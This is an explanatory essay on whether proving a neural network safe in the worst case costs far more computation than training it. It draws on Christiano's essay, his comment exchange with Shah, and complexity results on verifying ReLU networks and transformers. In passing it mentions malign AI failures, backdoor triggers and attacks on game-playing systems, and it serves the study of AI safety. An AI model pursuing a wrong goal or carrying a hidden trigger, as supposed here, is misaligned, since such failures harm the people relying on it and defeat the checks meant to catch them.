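# Does proving an AI system safe always cost far more than training it?

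## The two costs being compared and where the question comes from

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every input it could receive. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) notes that interest in it is greatest for critical systems, where a fault could kill people or destroy a great deal of property. Some AI safety researchers would like to apply it to neural networks, so that they know before a model is used that it will never do something catastrophic. One objection is that the proof might take orders of magnitude more computation than the training did. It is an open question whether that holds in general or only for some requirements and networks.

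### Training, and what a test score measures

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts from random parameters. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes how far the outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), works backwards through the network to find which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes those changes. It repeats this with further batches until the budget runs out. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, which is a large part of why anyone would want to prove things about it.

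Training takes T operations, which is roughly the number of examples processed times the operations per example. A query is one run of the model on one input. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward run, so a training example takes about as many operations as three queries. If a query takes 10⁹ operations, then 10²⁰ operations are enough for about 33 billion training examples.

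Developers usually judge a trained network by a test score, which is an average over inputs it did not see in training. Suppose a model handles 10,000 randomly drawn test inputs without a failure. We can then conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to about 300,000 failures over a billion uses, and the estimate applies only if those uses resemble the test inputs. A worst-case guarantee means that for every allowed input x, the output f(x) meets the requirement. This includes inputs that nobody thought to test and inputs chosen by an attacker.

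*A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics* (2023), a paper on software that allocates computing resources, presents a method in which an engineer describes the system and a solver searches all possible inputs, as an adversary would, for ones that cause bad behaviour. The paper compares verification to analysing how an algorithm's running time grows, and benchmarking to timing the algorithm with a clock. It also notes that the analysis may be too pessimistic if it makes too few assumptions about the inputs, so the choice of allowed inputs matters a good deal.

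Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where developers must avoid worst-case failures. High average performance does not seem to produce worst-case reliability. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI argued that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average-case capability, citing attacks that beat even superhuman game-playing systems.

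### Specifications and certificates

A specification states the requirement precisely. A certificate is an object a checker can confirm, such as a proof or a computed bound, which establishes that the system meets the requirement.

Suppose the network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁), and outputs h₁ − h₂. The specification is that the output never exceeds 3. There are infinitely many inputs, so we can't test them all, but simple arithmetic proves that the specification holds. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, the output is at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are the certificate, which anyone can check by redoing the arithmetic.

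The bound is loose, because the output always equals x₂ and so its true maximum is 1. Adding up ranges in this way is a relaxation, which takes less computation than finding the exact maximum and gives a bound that is sound but may be higher than necessary. The loose bound was enough here because the limit was 3. If the limit had been 1.5, the property would still have been true, but proving it would have required a more precise calculation, which takes more computation.

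A certificate is also of little use if what it proves doesn't match what people wanted. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* stresses Avra Cohn's point that verifying a chip relates two mathematical abstractions, one of the chip and one of the designers' intentions. *Lean-PEP* (2026) addresses the match between proof and intended problem for worst-case bounds on optimisation algorithms. The numbers in such a certificate become a theorem only after someone has verified the algebra exactly and connected its coordinates and constraints to the intended problem. The system makes this connection with a general theorem, proved once, that extends each new certificate to every run of the algorithm that the assumptions allow. Part of the work can therefore be reused, which will matter for anyone who verifies more than one model.

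### The overhead ratio

Write V for the cost of verifying a model. The overhead ratio is r = V/T, the cost of verification divided by the cost of training. The definition looks innocent, but people can put quite different things into V:

- Writing the specification. This is mostly people's time. If the specification is itself a program, such as a slow model that judges outputs, each query to it costs computation too.
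- Finding the certificate. The effort is hard to predict. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports search times for programs that involve chance. For a program named cohencu-11, the search found a certificate for one property in 5 seconds and for another in 207. Some searches on other programs took more than ten minutes, and some found nothing within the budget.
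- Checking the certificate. The check itself may be quick, but somebody has to build the checker and, for full assurance, prove the checker correct. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), an AI coding agent wrote compiler optimisations that produce certificates. For one of them, checks failed because the agent's code left out entries for branches that the program would never take. A later session extended the checker's reasoning, and a further one had to bring the checker's correctness proof up to date.
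- Changing the training so that a certificate exists. Certified training means training a network so that a chosen verifier can prove a property of it cheaply. It moves part of the cost out of the proof and into the training run.
- Lost performance, if the provable network is worse at its job. One way to price this is by the extra training that it would take to win the performance back.
- Extra cost at run time, if the guarantee depends on a slower network or on a check at every use. This grows with the number of uses.

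If training takes T = 10²⁰ operations and verification takes V = 10¹⁸, verification takes 1 per cent as many operations as training, or as many as a billion queries at 10⁹ operations each. If V = 10²³, the proof takes a thousand times as many operations as training, or as many as a hundred trillion queries. Even for the same project and the same proof, V can vary widely between those figures depending on what it includes. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The example assumes certified training that doubles the operations needed for training, and a run-time check that adds 10 per cent to the operations in each of a trillion uses.

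| What V includes | V (operations) | r |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and checking the certificate | 10¹⁸ | 0.01 |
| The same, plus certified training | about 10²⁰ | about 1 |
| The same, plus the run-time check | about 2 × 10²⁰ | about 2 |
| Finding and checking alone, when the search goes badly | 10²³ | 1,000 |

So a claim that verification takes few resources, or far too many, means little unless we know which of these costs it covers. Most of the rest of the argument in the forum exchange is about the cost of finding the certificate, measured in queries.

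### Christiano's essay

The question in this form goes back to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. He published the essay *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* on 1 February 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, later reposted it. Christiano argues that a good average on the training distribution is not enough, because a powerful system might quickly do irreversible damage. He accepts benign failures, in which a system behaves oddly in a strange situation, but wants to rule out malign failures, in which it applies its intelligence to the wrong goal. His target is a model that may sometimes give useless outputs but never gives one that an overseer, ideally one much smarter than the model, would judge catastrophic.

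The essay considers adversarial training (searching for inputs that cause failure and training on them), transparency (looking inside the model) and verification. In *Alignment Newsletter #43*, Rohin Shah (2019) summarizes the two problems with verification as the difficulty of knowing what to specify and the large amount of computation it requires.

Christiano is guardedly hopeful about the expense of verification, which he calls complexity. Developers can train the model to be easier to verify, and they may only need to certify some "easy" property that the model satisfies with slack. Under those conditions, he writes, "it's not clearly doomed". This is a weak claim, and he does not say what makes a property easy.

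He does explain why a proof need not be as long as the list of inputs. The simplest proof that a model never behaves badly lists every possible input and shows that each is fine. That list is exponentially long, with about 10³⁰¹ entries for a model with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs. A proof can be shorter if it allows an adversary, who is searching for a bad input, more attacks than really exist and shows that even those fail. In the small network above, the range calculation lets the adversary pick h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 together, though no real input produces that pair, and this shortens the proof to three lines of arithmetic. But allowing these extra attacks makes some true properties unprovable, which is why he asks for slack.

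Specification seemed to him a worse problem, at first "an unfixable deal-breaker", because nobody can write down a formula for catastrophic behaviour. He suggested using a slow model of the overseer as the specification. That model doesn't have to run after deployment, so it can be far slower than the model being tested, and verification would transfer its reliability to a fast model. He also suggested building trusted overseers step by step from weaker ones, or doing without a conventional specification by adapting a catastrophe-checker to the adversary's enlarged set of attacks. He found none of these satisfactory on its own.

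### The exchange in the comments

The objection came in a comment on the repost and repeats, almost word for word, the opinion Shah printed in his newsletter of 29 January 2019. He was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). He has since become head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, the title Robert Wiblin gives him in a podcast interview.

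Shah said the lack of a specification would rule out verification unless other methods could help. He thought carrying guarantees from one model to another might work in principle, but only with very large resources. The usual methods rely on unlimited, fast queries to the specification, whereas each query to a slow model of an overseer takes a lot of resources. He expected large gains because few people had worked on this setting.

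Christiano answered that the speed of the specification was not the problem. If the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification takes only somewhat more compute. The arithmetic supports his claim, to a point. Suppose that every check takes one query to the model and one to the specification, and that a model query takes one unit of compute. If a specification query takes three units, a check takes four, which is double the two units it would take if both queries used the same amount.

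Shah called this fair and said he had probably been assuming a very fast model. He then restated the worry in terms of the number of queries. His intuition was that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries, to the model or the specification, than training, and that the ratio gets worse as the environment becomes more complex. He added that this intuition weakens if the training distribution is so broad that it "covers everything the environment can do", mostly because training then takes much more work. The overhead ratio r falls because T rises, while verification takes no less work than before.

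Christiano replied that he was not sure whether this was true in general. He suggested that the property might be easy to satisfy. For example, a model with random parameters might already have it, or a small change to any given model might be enough to secure it. Meanwhile, the behaviour that training aims at might be so hard to achieve that it takes up almost all of the model's capacity. In such a case, he wrote, "it seems possible that verification won't add too much."

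Shah agreed that his claim "is not always true and so isn't a clear obstruction."

Christiano described a kind of case in which the gap might be small, but he did not name a network or a property that fits it. Shah withdrew only the claim that the gap is universal. He did not say that the gap is rare, or that the properties people care about for safety are among the easy ones. He had also raised the difficulty of extending a specification to all possible inputs, and nobody in the thread answered that point separately. Christiano's optimism does not seem to have been limited to this exchange. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists verification among the tools he is hopeful about for inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the goal that its training rewarded.

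### When a cost becomes an obstruction

Here, an "obstruction" means a cost so large that no developer could pay it, not just an unwelcome extra cost. People in the field often call the extra cost of making a system safe an alignment tax, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it hopes for an aligned system at a "manageable alignment tax". An overhead ratio of 0.01 is clearly manageable, and a ratio of 1 would be painful, but a developer who cared enough could pay it.

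A ratio of 1,000 is harder to classify, because whether it is practical depends on T. Verifying a toy network that took 10¹² operations to train would take 10¹⁵, which one modern graphics processor can do in minutes at most. But a developer who has already spent most of a budget on the training run could not pay for the proof. That developer could still verify a model that cost about a thousandth as much to train, while rivals who skip the proof spend everything on capability. In *My research methodology*, Christiano looks for "competitive" algorithms that avoid the worst failures, and a method that kept its users a thousandfold behind would hardly qualify.

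This is also why the second half of Shah's intuition, that the ratio worsens as the environment becomes more complex, matters at least as much as the first. A fixed ratio of 10 would be a manageable burden at any scale, but if the ratio is 10 for today's small networks and keeps growing with the complexity of the task, it will eventually make verification impractical, probably for the very systems that people most want to verify.

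## The case that proof generally costs far more than training

Someone who thinks Shah's intuition about the number of queries holds in general can defend it in two steps. The first is to count the queries a verifier needs if it sees only the model's outputs. That count doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights (the parameters that multiply the signals inside the network), so the second step uses complexity theory, where nobody has a fast general method for exact verification.

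### Counting random tests

If the model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that N independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. If they all pass, we can rule out with 95 per cent confidence any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent, so the largest p we can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N.

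Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 × 10⁹ tests without a failure. At three queries per training example, one pass through a training set of 10⁶ examples takes 3 × 10⁶ queries, so the tests take a thousand times as many. If training makes a hundred passes, the tests take only ten times as many. For a model trained on 33 billion examples, one pass takes about 10¹¹ queries, and the tests add 3 per cent. So random testing takes far more queries than training only when the training run is small.

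It also falls well short of a worst-case guarantee. If we divide the inputs into 10²⁰ equally likely cells, a model with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ can still fail every time in 10¹¹ of them, and an attacker needs only one.

### Covering every input

A verifier with access only to a model's outputs needs some assumption about how the model behaves between tested inputs, because otherwise any untested input could violate the requirement. The usual assumption is that the output changes at a bounded rate. Suppose a model takes ten numbers as input, each between 0 and 1, and changing each number by at most δ changes the output by at most 2δ. Suppose also that the requirement is an upper limit on the output, and that the output is exactly 0.01 below that limit everywhere. This gap is the model's slack.

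Each query now shows that the output stays within the limit throughout a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 0.01, centred on the tested point. Inside that cube, no input differs from its tested value by more than 0.005, so the output can't rise by more than 0.01 and can't pass the limit. The cube has a volume of 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ and the whole input space has a volume of 1, so covering the space takes at least 10²⁰ queries. A grid with 100 cells per axis and a query at the centre of each cell covers it with exactly that many.

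This bound is well known in optimisation. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proved that finding the minimum of such a function to within ε takes at least (L/2ε)ⁿ queries, where L is the maximum rate of change and n the number of inputs. With L = 2, ε = 0.01 and n = 10, this again gives 10²⁰. Nesterov imagines an opponent who answers 0 to every query and chooses the function only after the search has stopped. If the search made fewer queries than there are cells, at least one cell is untested, and the opponent puts the dip there. Choosing the test points more cleverly doesn't improve the worst case, because a uniform grid is already the best method for it.

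The number of queries depends on the slack as well as on the number of inputs:

| Number of inputs | Slack 0.01 | Slack 0.1 | Slack 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| 11 | 10²² | 10¹¹ | 1 |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 |

With two inputs, querying the whole grid takes less computation than one pass through a million training examples. With ten inputs and a slack of 0.01, it takes about 3 × 10¹³ times as much computation as that pass, and each further input multiplies the number of queries by 100. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, which would take 10⁶¹⁴⁴ queries at the same slack. The last column is an exception because its slack is as large as the most the output could change between the centre of the space and its edge, so one query is enough for any number of inputs.

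The calculation slightly understates the verifier's work, because it assumes the rate of change is known. No number of queries could establish that rate, since the output might jump between two tested points.

### Why the ratio would grow with the environment

Each observable feature of the environment that can vary independently adds an axis to the grid. If a driving model also has to handle rain, fog and low sun, the verifier must cover their combinations with everything else, including those that almost never happen. Training doesn't require this, and most of the cells never appear in the training set. The precision of a test score also doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so the 3/N rule is the same for a model with ten inputs as for one with ten thousand.

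This is the best reason to expect the ratio to get worse, but it rests partly on an uneven comparison. If all we knew about the target behaviour was that it changes at a bounded rate, learning it would also take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A million examples are enough for a task with many inputs only because real tasks have far more structure than that. Training benefits from this structure, but the grid count is calculated as if the verifier could use none of it. A verifier might be able to use some of it, though the structure may not extend to the strange inputs that a worst-case guarantee has to cover.

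The argument also weakens, as Shah himself said, if the training distribution has to cover everything the environment can do. If training needs one example in every cell of the ten-dimensional grid, it takes 3 × 10²⁰ queries and the grid check takes 10²⁰, so the overhead ratio is about a third. That low ratio doesn't help a developer who can't run 10²⁰ queries for either purpose.

### A verifier that reads the weights

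The grid count treats the model as a black box that a verifier can run but not inspect. Nesterov's opponent can delay choosing the function only because the searcher sees nothing but answers. A neural network's weights already specify its function in full.

In the simplest case, the output is a weighted sum of ten inputs, w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀, with each input between 0 and 1. The output is highest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every other input is 0, so the maximum is the sum of the positive weights. Finding it takes at most nine additions, or 3,071 if there are 3,072 inputs. If the absolute values of the ten weights add up to 2, the function has exactly the rate of change assumed above, and a verifier given only that rate would need 10²⁰ queries when the slack is 0.01.

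For a network with several layers, a verifier can carry ranges forward from the inputs, as the first section did for two units. To find the highest value a unit could receive, it multiplies each positive weight by the top of the incoming range and each negative weight by the bottom, then adds the results. To find the lowest value, it swaps the top and bottom. This takes about as much computation as two queries and covers every allowed input without sampling.

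The looseness from the first section can also grow from layer to layer. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an online guide, gives the example of two units that both copy an input x between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but the range calculation allows anything from −2 to 2. The next layer starts from these inflated ranges and may inflate them further. If each layer doubled the excess, twenty layers would multiply it by about a million, and the bound would be useless for most purposes.

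Relaxations like this one take little compute, so the claim that proof generally takes a lot of compute can be defended only if proof requires an exact verifier. For every network and every requirement, an exact verifier either proves that the requirement holds or finds an input that violates it.

### How each unit splits the problem in two

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of incoming signals plus a constant. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z, and if z is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0. The unit is linear in each case, so the difficulty of a proof comes entirely from not knowing which case applies.

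The small network from the first section outputs h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, both units are always active and the output is x₂, so it is easy to prove the limit of 1.5 that the range calculation could not. If we allow inputs between −1 and 1, either unit can be inactive, and there are four cases to examine.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ | Output | Maximum |
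|---|---|---|---|
| positive (h₁ active) | positive (h₂ active) | x₂ | 1 |
| positive (h₁ active) | negative (h₂ inactive) | x₁ + x₂ | 1 |
| negative (h₁ inactive) | positive (h₂ active) | −x₁ | 0 |
| negative (h₁ inactive) | negative (h₂ inactive) | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear limits. Computers can solve a linear program in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But with n units that could each be in either of two states, there can be 2ⁿ rows to solve.

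Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked with 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs separately would mean solving about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs. Their program lets some units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs aren't enough. Earlier specialised tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the aircraft networks, and found that they could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during the search.

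They also argued that no such improvement would make verification fast in the worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The question here is whether some allowed input violates the requirement.

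Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the conclusion but found gaps in both halves of the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the offending input itself as the short proof of a "yes", but an input is a list of real numbers, and they had not shown that it always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive units, which has one bit per unit. Checking it requires solving only one linear program. Exact verification therefore takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Their extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem remains in NP for any piecewise-linear activation function.

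The other half of the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. It uses 3SAT, an NP-complete problem in which a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. Then "not c" is 1 − c, and "a or b or c" is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 if all are 0. A final unit adds up the clauses. The sum equals the number of clauses only if the input satisfies the whole formula, so a verifier that can determine whether the network ever reaches that sum can also solve 3SAT.

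But a network also accepts inputs such as 0.3, which is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues' first method for excluding these inputs didn't work. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1, and made z = 0 part of the condition. Katz and colleagues published a different repair. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is still NP-hard with a single layer and a single output. The result now appears in teaching material such as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026).

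A network that violates its requirement always has a short proof of the violation. Safety is the "no" answer to the question of whether a network violates its requirement, and a problem's being in NP doesn't guarantee short proofs of "no" answers. If every safe network had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal. So in the worst case the certificate may be enormous, and even checking it would then take a lot of computation.

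Some accounts draw a stronger conclusion than NP-completeness supports. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) infers from it that a complete verifier must take exponential time in the worst case. NP-completeness implies only that the verifier can't always finish in polynomial time, assuming P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method. Exponential growth requires a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Most researchers find both assumptions plausible, so the difference matters less in practice than for knowing what has been proved.

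### Attempts to escape the hardness by restricting the network

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested several reasonable restrictions to see whether NP-completeness comes only from unrealistic networks, and mostly found that the problem stays hard.

Proof might be feasible for networks with few inputs, since the grid count was manageable in two dimensions. A single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs can cut a two-dimensional input space into about 500,000 regions. The network is linear on each region, so a program can check them one by one. In ten dimensions there can be about 3 × 10²³ regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth. They studied the problem of deciding whether a network's output is ever positive. For a network with n hidden units, d inputs and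 ℓ layers (counting the output layer), going through all the regions takes time of order n^((ℓ−1)d), times a polynomial in the size of the network's description.

They proved that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, every exact method for networks of a fixed depth ℓ needs time of at least n^(cd), where n is the size of the network, d is the number of inputs and c is some constant. Brute force is therefore close to the best possible. They also proved that the problem is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in d, which means that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can have a running time bounded by a function of d times a fixed power of n. If depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

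This restores much of the grid argument, which was weaker once the verifier could read the weights. Each extra input multiplied the work by 100 with black-box access, and in the worst case it still multiplies the work by some power of the number of hidden units with full access. So Shah's worry about complex environments has a rigorous counterpart, at least for the hardest networks of a given size.

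Using narrow networks doesn't make verification easier either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) compares a network to a program, and its width (the number of units per layer) to the number of registers in which the program can keep values. Very few registers are enough to make verification as hard as it is for wide networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks only four units wide, with four inputs between 0 and 1. The construction simulates a computer step by step, using more layers for more steps, so depth makes up for the missing width.

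Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that adding random noise to a network's weights does not remove the difficulty either. Noise could have helped if hard networks depended on exact coincidences among their weights, which it would destroy. It does help the simplex method for linear programs, which is slow on specially built examples but fast once the numbers are slightly perturbed. Soltanalian let an adversary choose a network, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and constant. No exact verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial for every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, which few people expect.

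His proof starts from 3SAT formulas with m clauses in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard. For each formula, he builds a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses any assignment can satisfy. A satisfiable formula therefore gives a network that reaches 20m/60, and an unsatisfiable one gives a network that never exceeds 18m/60, so he sets the limit between them at 19m/60. As m grows, the noise adds up over more weights, but the margin of m/60 grows just as fast. The chance that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8).

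This matters for Christiano's hope about slack, because the safe networks in Soltanalian's construction stay about 5 per cent below the limit, and deciding that they are safe is still hard. Froese and colleagues proved the stronger result that even approximating a network's maximum to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. A large safety margin, measured as a multiple of the limit, therefore does not by itself make every network easy to verify. It could still help with particular networks for which a relaxation is fairly tight.

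Other results suggest that realistic details can make the problem harder. Computers use numbers with a fixed number of bits, but most of the proofs assume exact arithmetic. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a theorem by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in fixed-bit arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the requirements refer to the bits themselves. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP. The paper also considers backdoors, in which a fixed trigger added to an input makes the network misbehave. To prove that a network has no such trigger, a verifier must search over possible triggers and, for each one, check how the network behaves on many inputs. A fixed number of ordinary verification calls can't replace the search over triggers.

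The hardness results are even stronger for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) analyses an idealised kind in which each attention step, which looks up earlier parts of the input, picks a single position. Checking whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same inputs is at least as hard as any problem that needs exponential memory. The paper also reports a proof that verification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case, for more realistic transformers whose numerical precision is finite but has no upper limit. A deployed model has fixed precision and a maximum input length, so the question is decidable in principle, if only by trying every input. The proof of exponential hardness also relies on transformers that contain very large counters, so the paper suggests looking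 for kinds that can't build these and might be easier to verify.

### Training to the optimum is also hard

Training is harder than proof by the standard these theorems use, so they do not show that proof takes more resources than training.

*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) studies the problem of deciding whether a given network layout has weights that bring the total error on a given set of training examples down to a given threshold. It proves that this problem is complete for a class called ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals). The typical problem in ∃ℝ is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE, and most experts believe it is strictly larger than NP. If so, optimal training is harder than exact verification of a ReLU network.

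The difference comes from what is unknown in each problem. A verifier is given the weights and searches for an input. Once it has fixed which units are active, every unknown is multiplied by a known number, so the problem is linear. In training, the weights are unknown, and they multiply each other. Even a chain of two units without ReLU computes b × a × x, so fitting it to data means solving equations that contain the product ab of two unknowns. With many weights and examples, this becomes a general system of polynomial equations. The proof by Abrahamsen and colleagues accordingly uses one hidden layer of units that only add up weighted inputs.

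They noted three limits on what this result means for practice. They had chosen a layout of connections that is especially hard to train, they didn't know whether it is also hard to get merely close to the smallest possible error, and their result assumes exact arithmetic, while real training uses rounded numbers. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed the first limit by proving the same completeness for an ordinary layout with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. For some data sets made only of whole numbers, every perfect fit needs irrational weights. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such results, adds that with certain other activation functions the training problem may not even be decidable.

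Bertschinger and colleagues also point out that the difficulty vanishes when the network has more hidden units than there are training examples and no two examples contradict each other, because weights that fit every example exactly then always exist. In their hard cases, the number of examples is at least some fixed fraction of the number of hidden units, so a network that is large enough for its data avoids them.

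### Why the theorems do not rank the two costs

Nobody takes ∃ℝ-completeness as evidence that training is impractical, because developers don't solve the problem it describes. They run gradient descent, the training procedure described in the first section, and stop when the loss is low enough. Bertschinger and colleagues note that gradient descent generally has no guarantee on running time or the quality of the result, but that it still trains networks with millions of units.

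Verifiers can take shortcuts too. A range calculation or a tighter relaxation runs in polynomial time but sometimes returns "don't know", and a search like that of Katz and colleagues may finish long before it has tried all the cases. Comparing exact verification in the worst case with gradient descent in favorable cases holds the two tasks to different standards. Both are intractable in the worst case, where training is probably the harder of the two, and the theorems don't cover favorable cases of either.

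Defenders of the general gap can still reply that a developer who settles for less than the best result loses much more in verification than in training. If training misses the optimum, the model is slightly worse but usually still useful. If the search for a proof stops halfway, the developer has no guarantee, because a bad input may be in the part that wasn't searched. I think this reply is correct, but it doesn't show how often the search stops halfway. Also, the hardness theorems are about methods that must work for every network of a certain kind, including networks built to encode logic puzzles, while a developer needs a proof for only one network and can choose which one to train.

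Complexity classes are also too coarse to determine the ratio of proof compute to training compute, because an exponential method could easily need less compute than a polynomial one. For example, a search that is exponential in the number of undecided ReLUs solves about a million linear programs if 20 units are undecided, while a polynomial method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of units takes 10¹⁸ steps on a network with a million units.

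Worst-case complexity therefore does not show whether training or verification is harder in practice. The query count does support a general gap for verifiers that see only outputs, when there are many inputs and the slack is small. For verifiers that read the weights, the theorems establish that some networks are very hard to verify, but not that training produces such networks. Soltanalian says his own theorem does not claim that typical trained networks are usually hard to verify.

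## The case that the gap depends on the property and the behaviour

Christiano's counterexample requires a property that takes little work to prove, which keeps V small, and a behaviour that takes a lot of training, which makes T large. Nobody in the exchange doubted that some behaviours take a lot of training. But Christiano used the word "easy" in more than one sense, and a property can be easy in one sense and still be very hard to prove.

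### Three meanings of "easy"

In the comments, Christiano gave two examples, a property that a random model already has and a property that some model near any given model has. In his essay, he asks for slack in the trained model itself. A very small model can show that these conditions are different.

Suppose the model is a weighted sum of ten inputs between 0 and 1, and training starts from weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. The output can't exceed 10 × 0.1 = 1 at the start, so every such model meets the requirement "the output never exceeds 1", and adding up the positive weights proves it. Training may then raise the weights until the output can reach 5, and the requirement no longer holds.

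Some model near the trained one still has the property, though. If the developer replaces the output y with min(y, 1), the new model never exceeds 1, and the proof of this doesn't involve the weights. Whether the new model counts as "near" depends on how we measure nearness, which Christiano didn't specify. The new model has the same weights plus one extra operation, and its output differs only where the old model exceeded 1, but no small change to the weights alone would have made the old model comply.

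Slack is a separate factor, and a proof can be easy without it. The capped model has no slack because its output reaches the limit of 1 exactly, yet the proof is still trivial. If the developer leaves the model uncapped and only needs the output to stay below 10, the slack is 5, and a rough bound may be enough.

### One Go network, two properties

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and may also pass, so a Go network has to score 362 possible moves. Two possible requirements for such a network are that it never plays an illegal move and that it never loses to a weak player, meaning one whom ordinary amateurs can beat. A random network meets neither requirement, because its highest-scoring move is more or less arbitrary and stones occupy most of the points late in a game.

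A mask on the network's output meets the first requirement. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how the program AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. To prove that a masked Go network always plays legally, we need to know that the rules code lists exactly the legal moves, that the mask gives every other move a probability of zero, and that the program never picks a move with a probability of zero. Passing is always legal, so the list is never empty. If the network gives every legal move a probability of exactly zero, the rescaling divides zero by zero, but one more line of code can deal with that, for example by making the program pass.

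Somebody still has to verify the rules code. This takes some work, because most rule sets forbid returning to an earlier board position, so the code has to store the whole game, but the work is the same for every network. In training, AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go against itself, with 800 simulated continuations per move. If a game lasts 200 moves and each simulation runs the network once, training takes about 3 × 10¹² queries, while the legality proof takes none. A network that needed ten times as much training could use the same proof, so the overhead ratio falls towards zero as the behaviour gets harder to learn, which is the situation Christiano described.

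Training alone doesn't guarantee that a chess model will play legally. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models on game records without a mask, so the models had to learn the rules from examples. Another program then played white against each model. Before each move, the program looked for the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. All 24 models made at least one illegal move.

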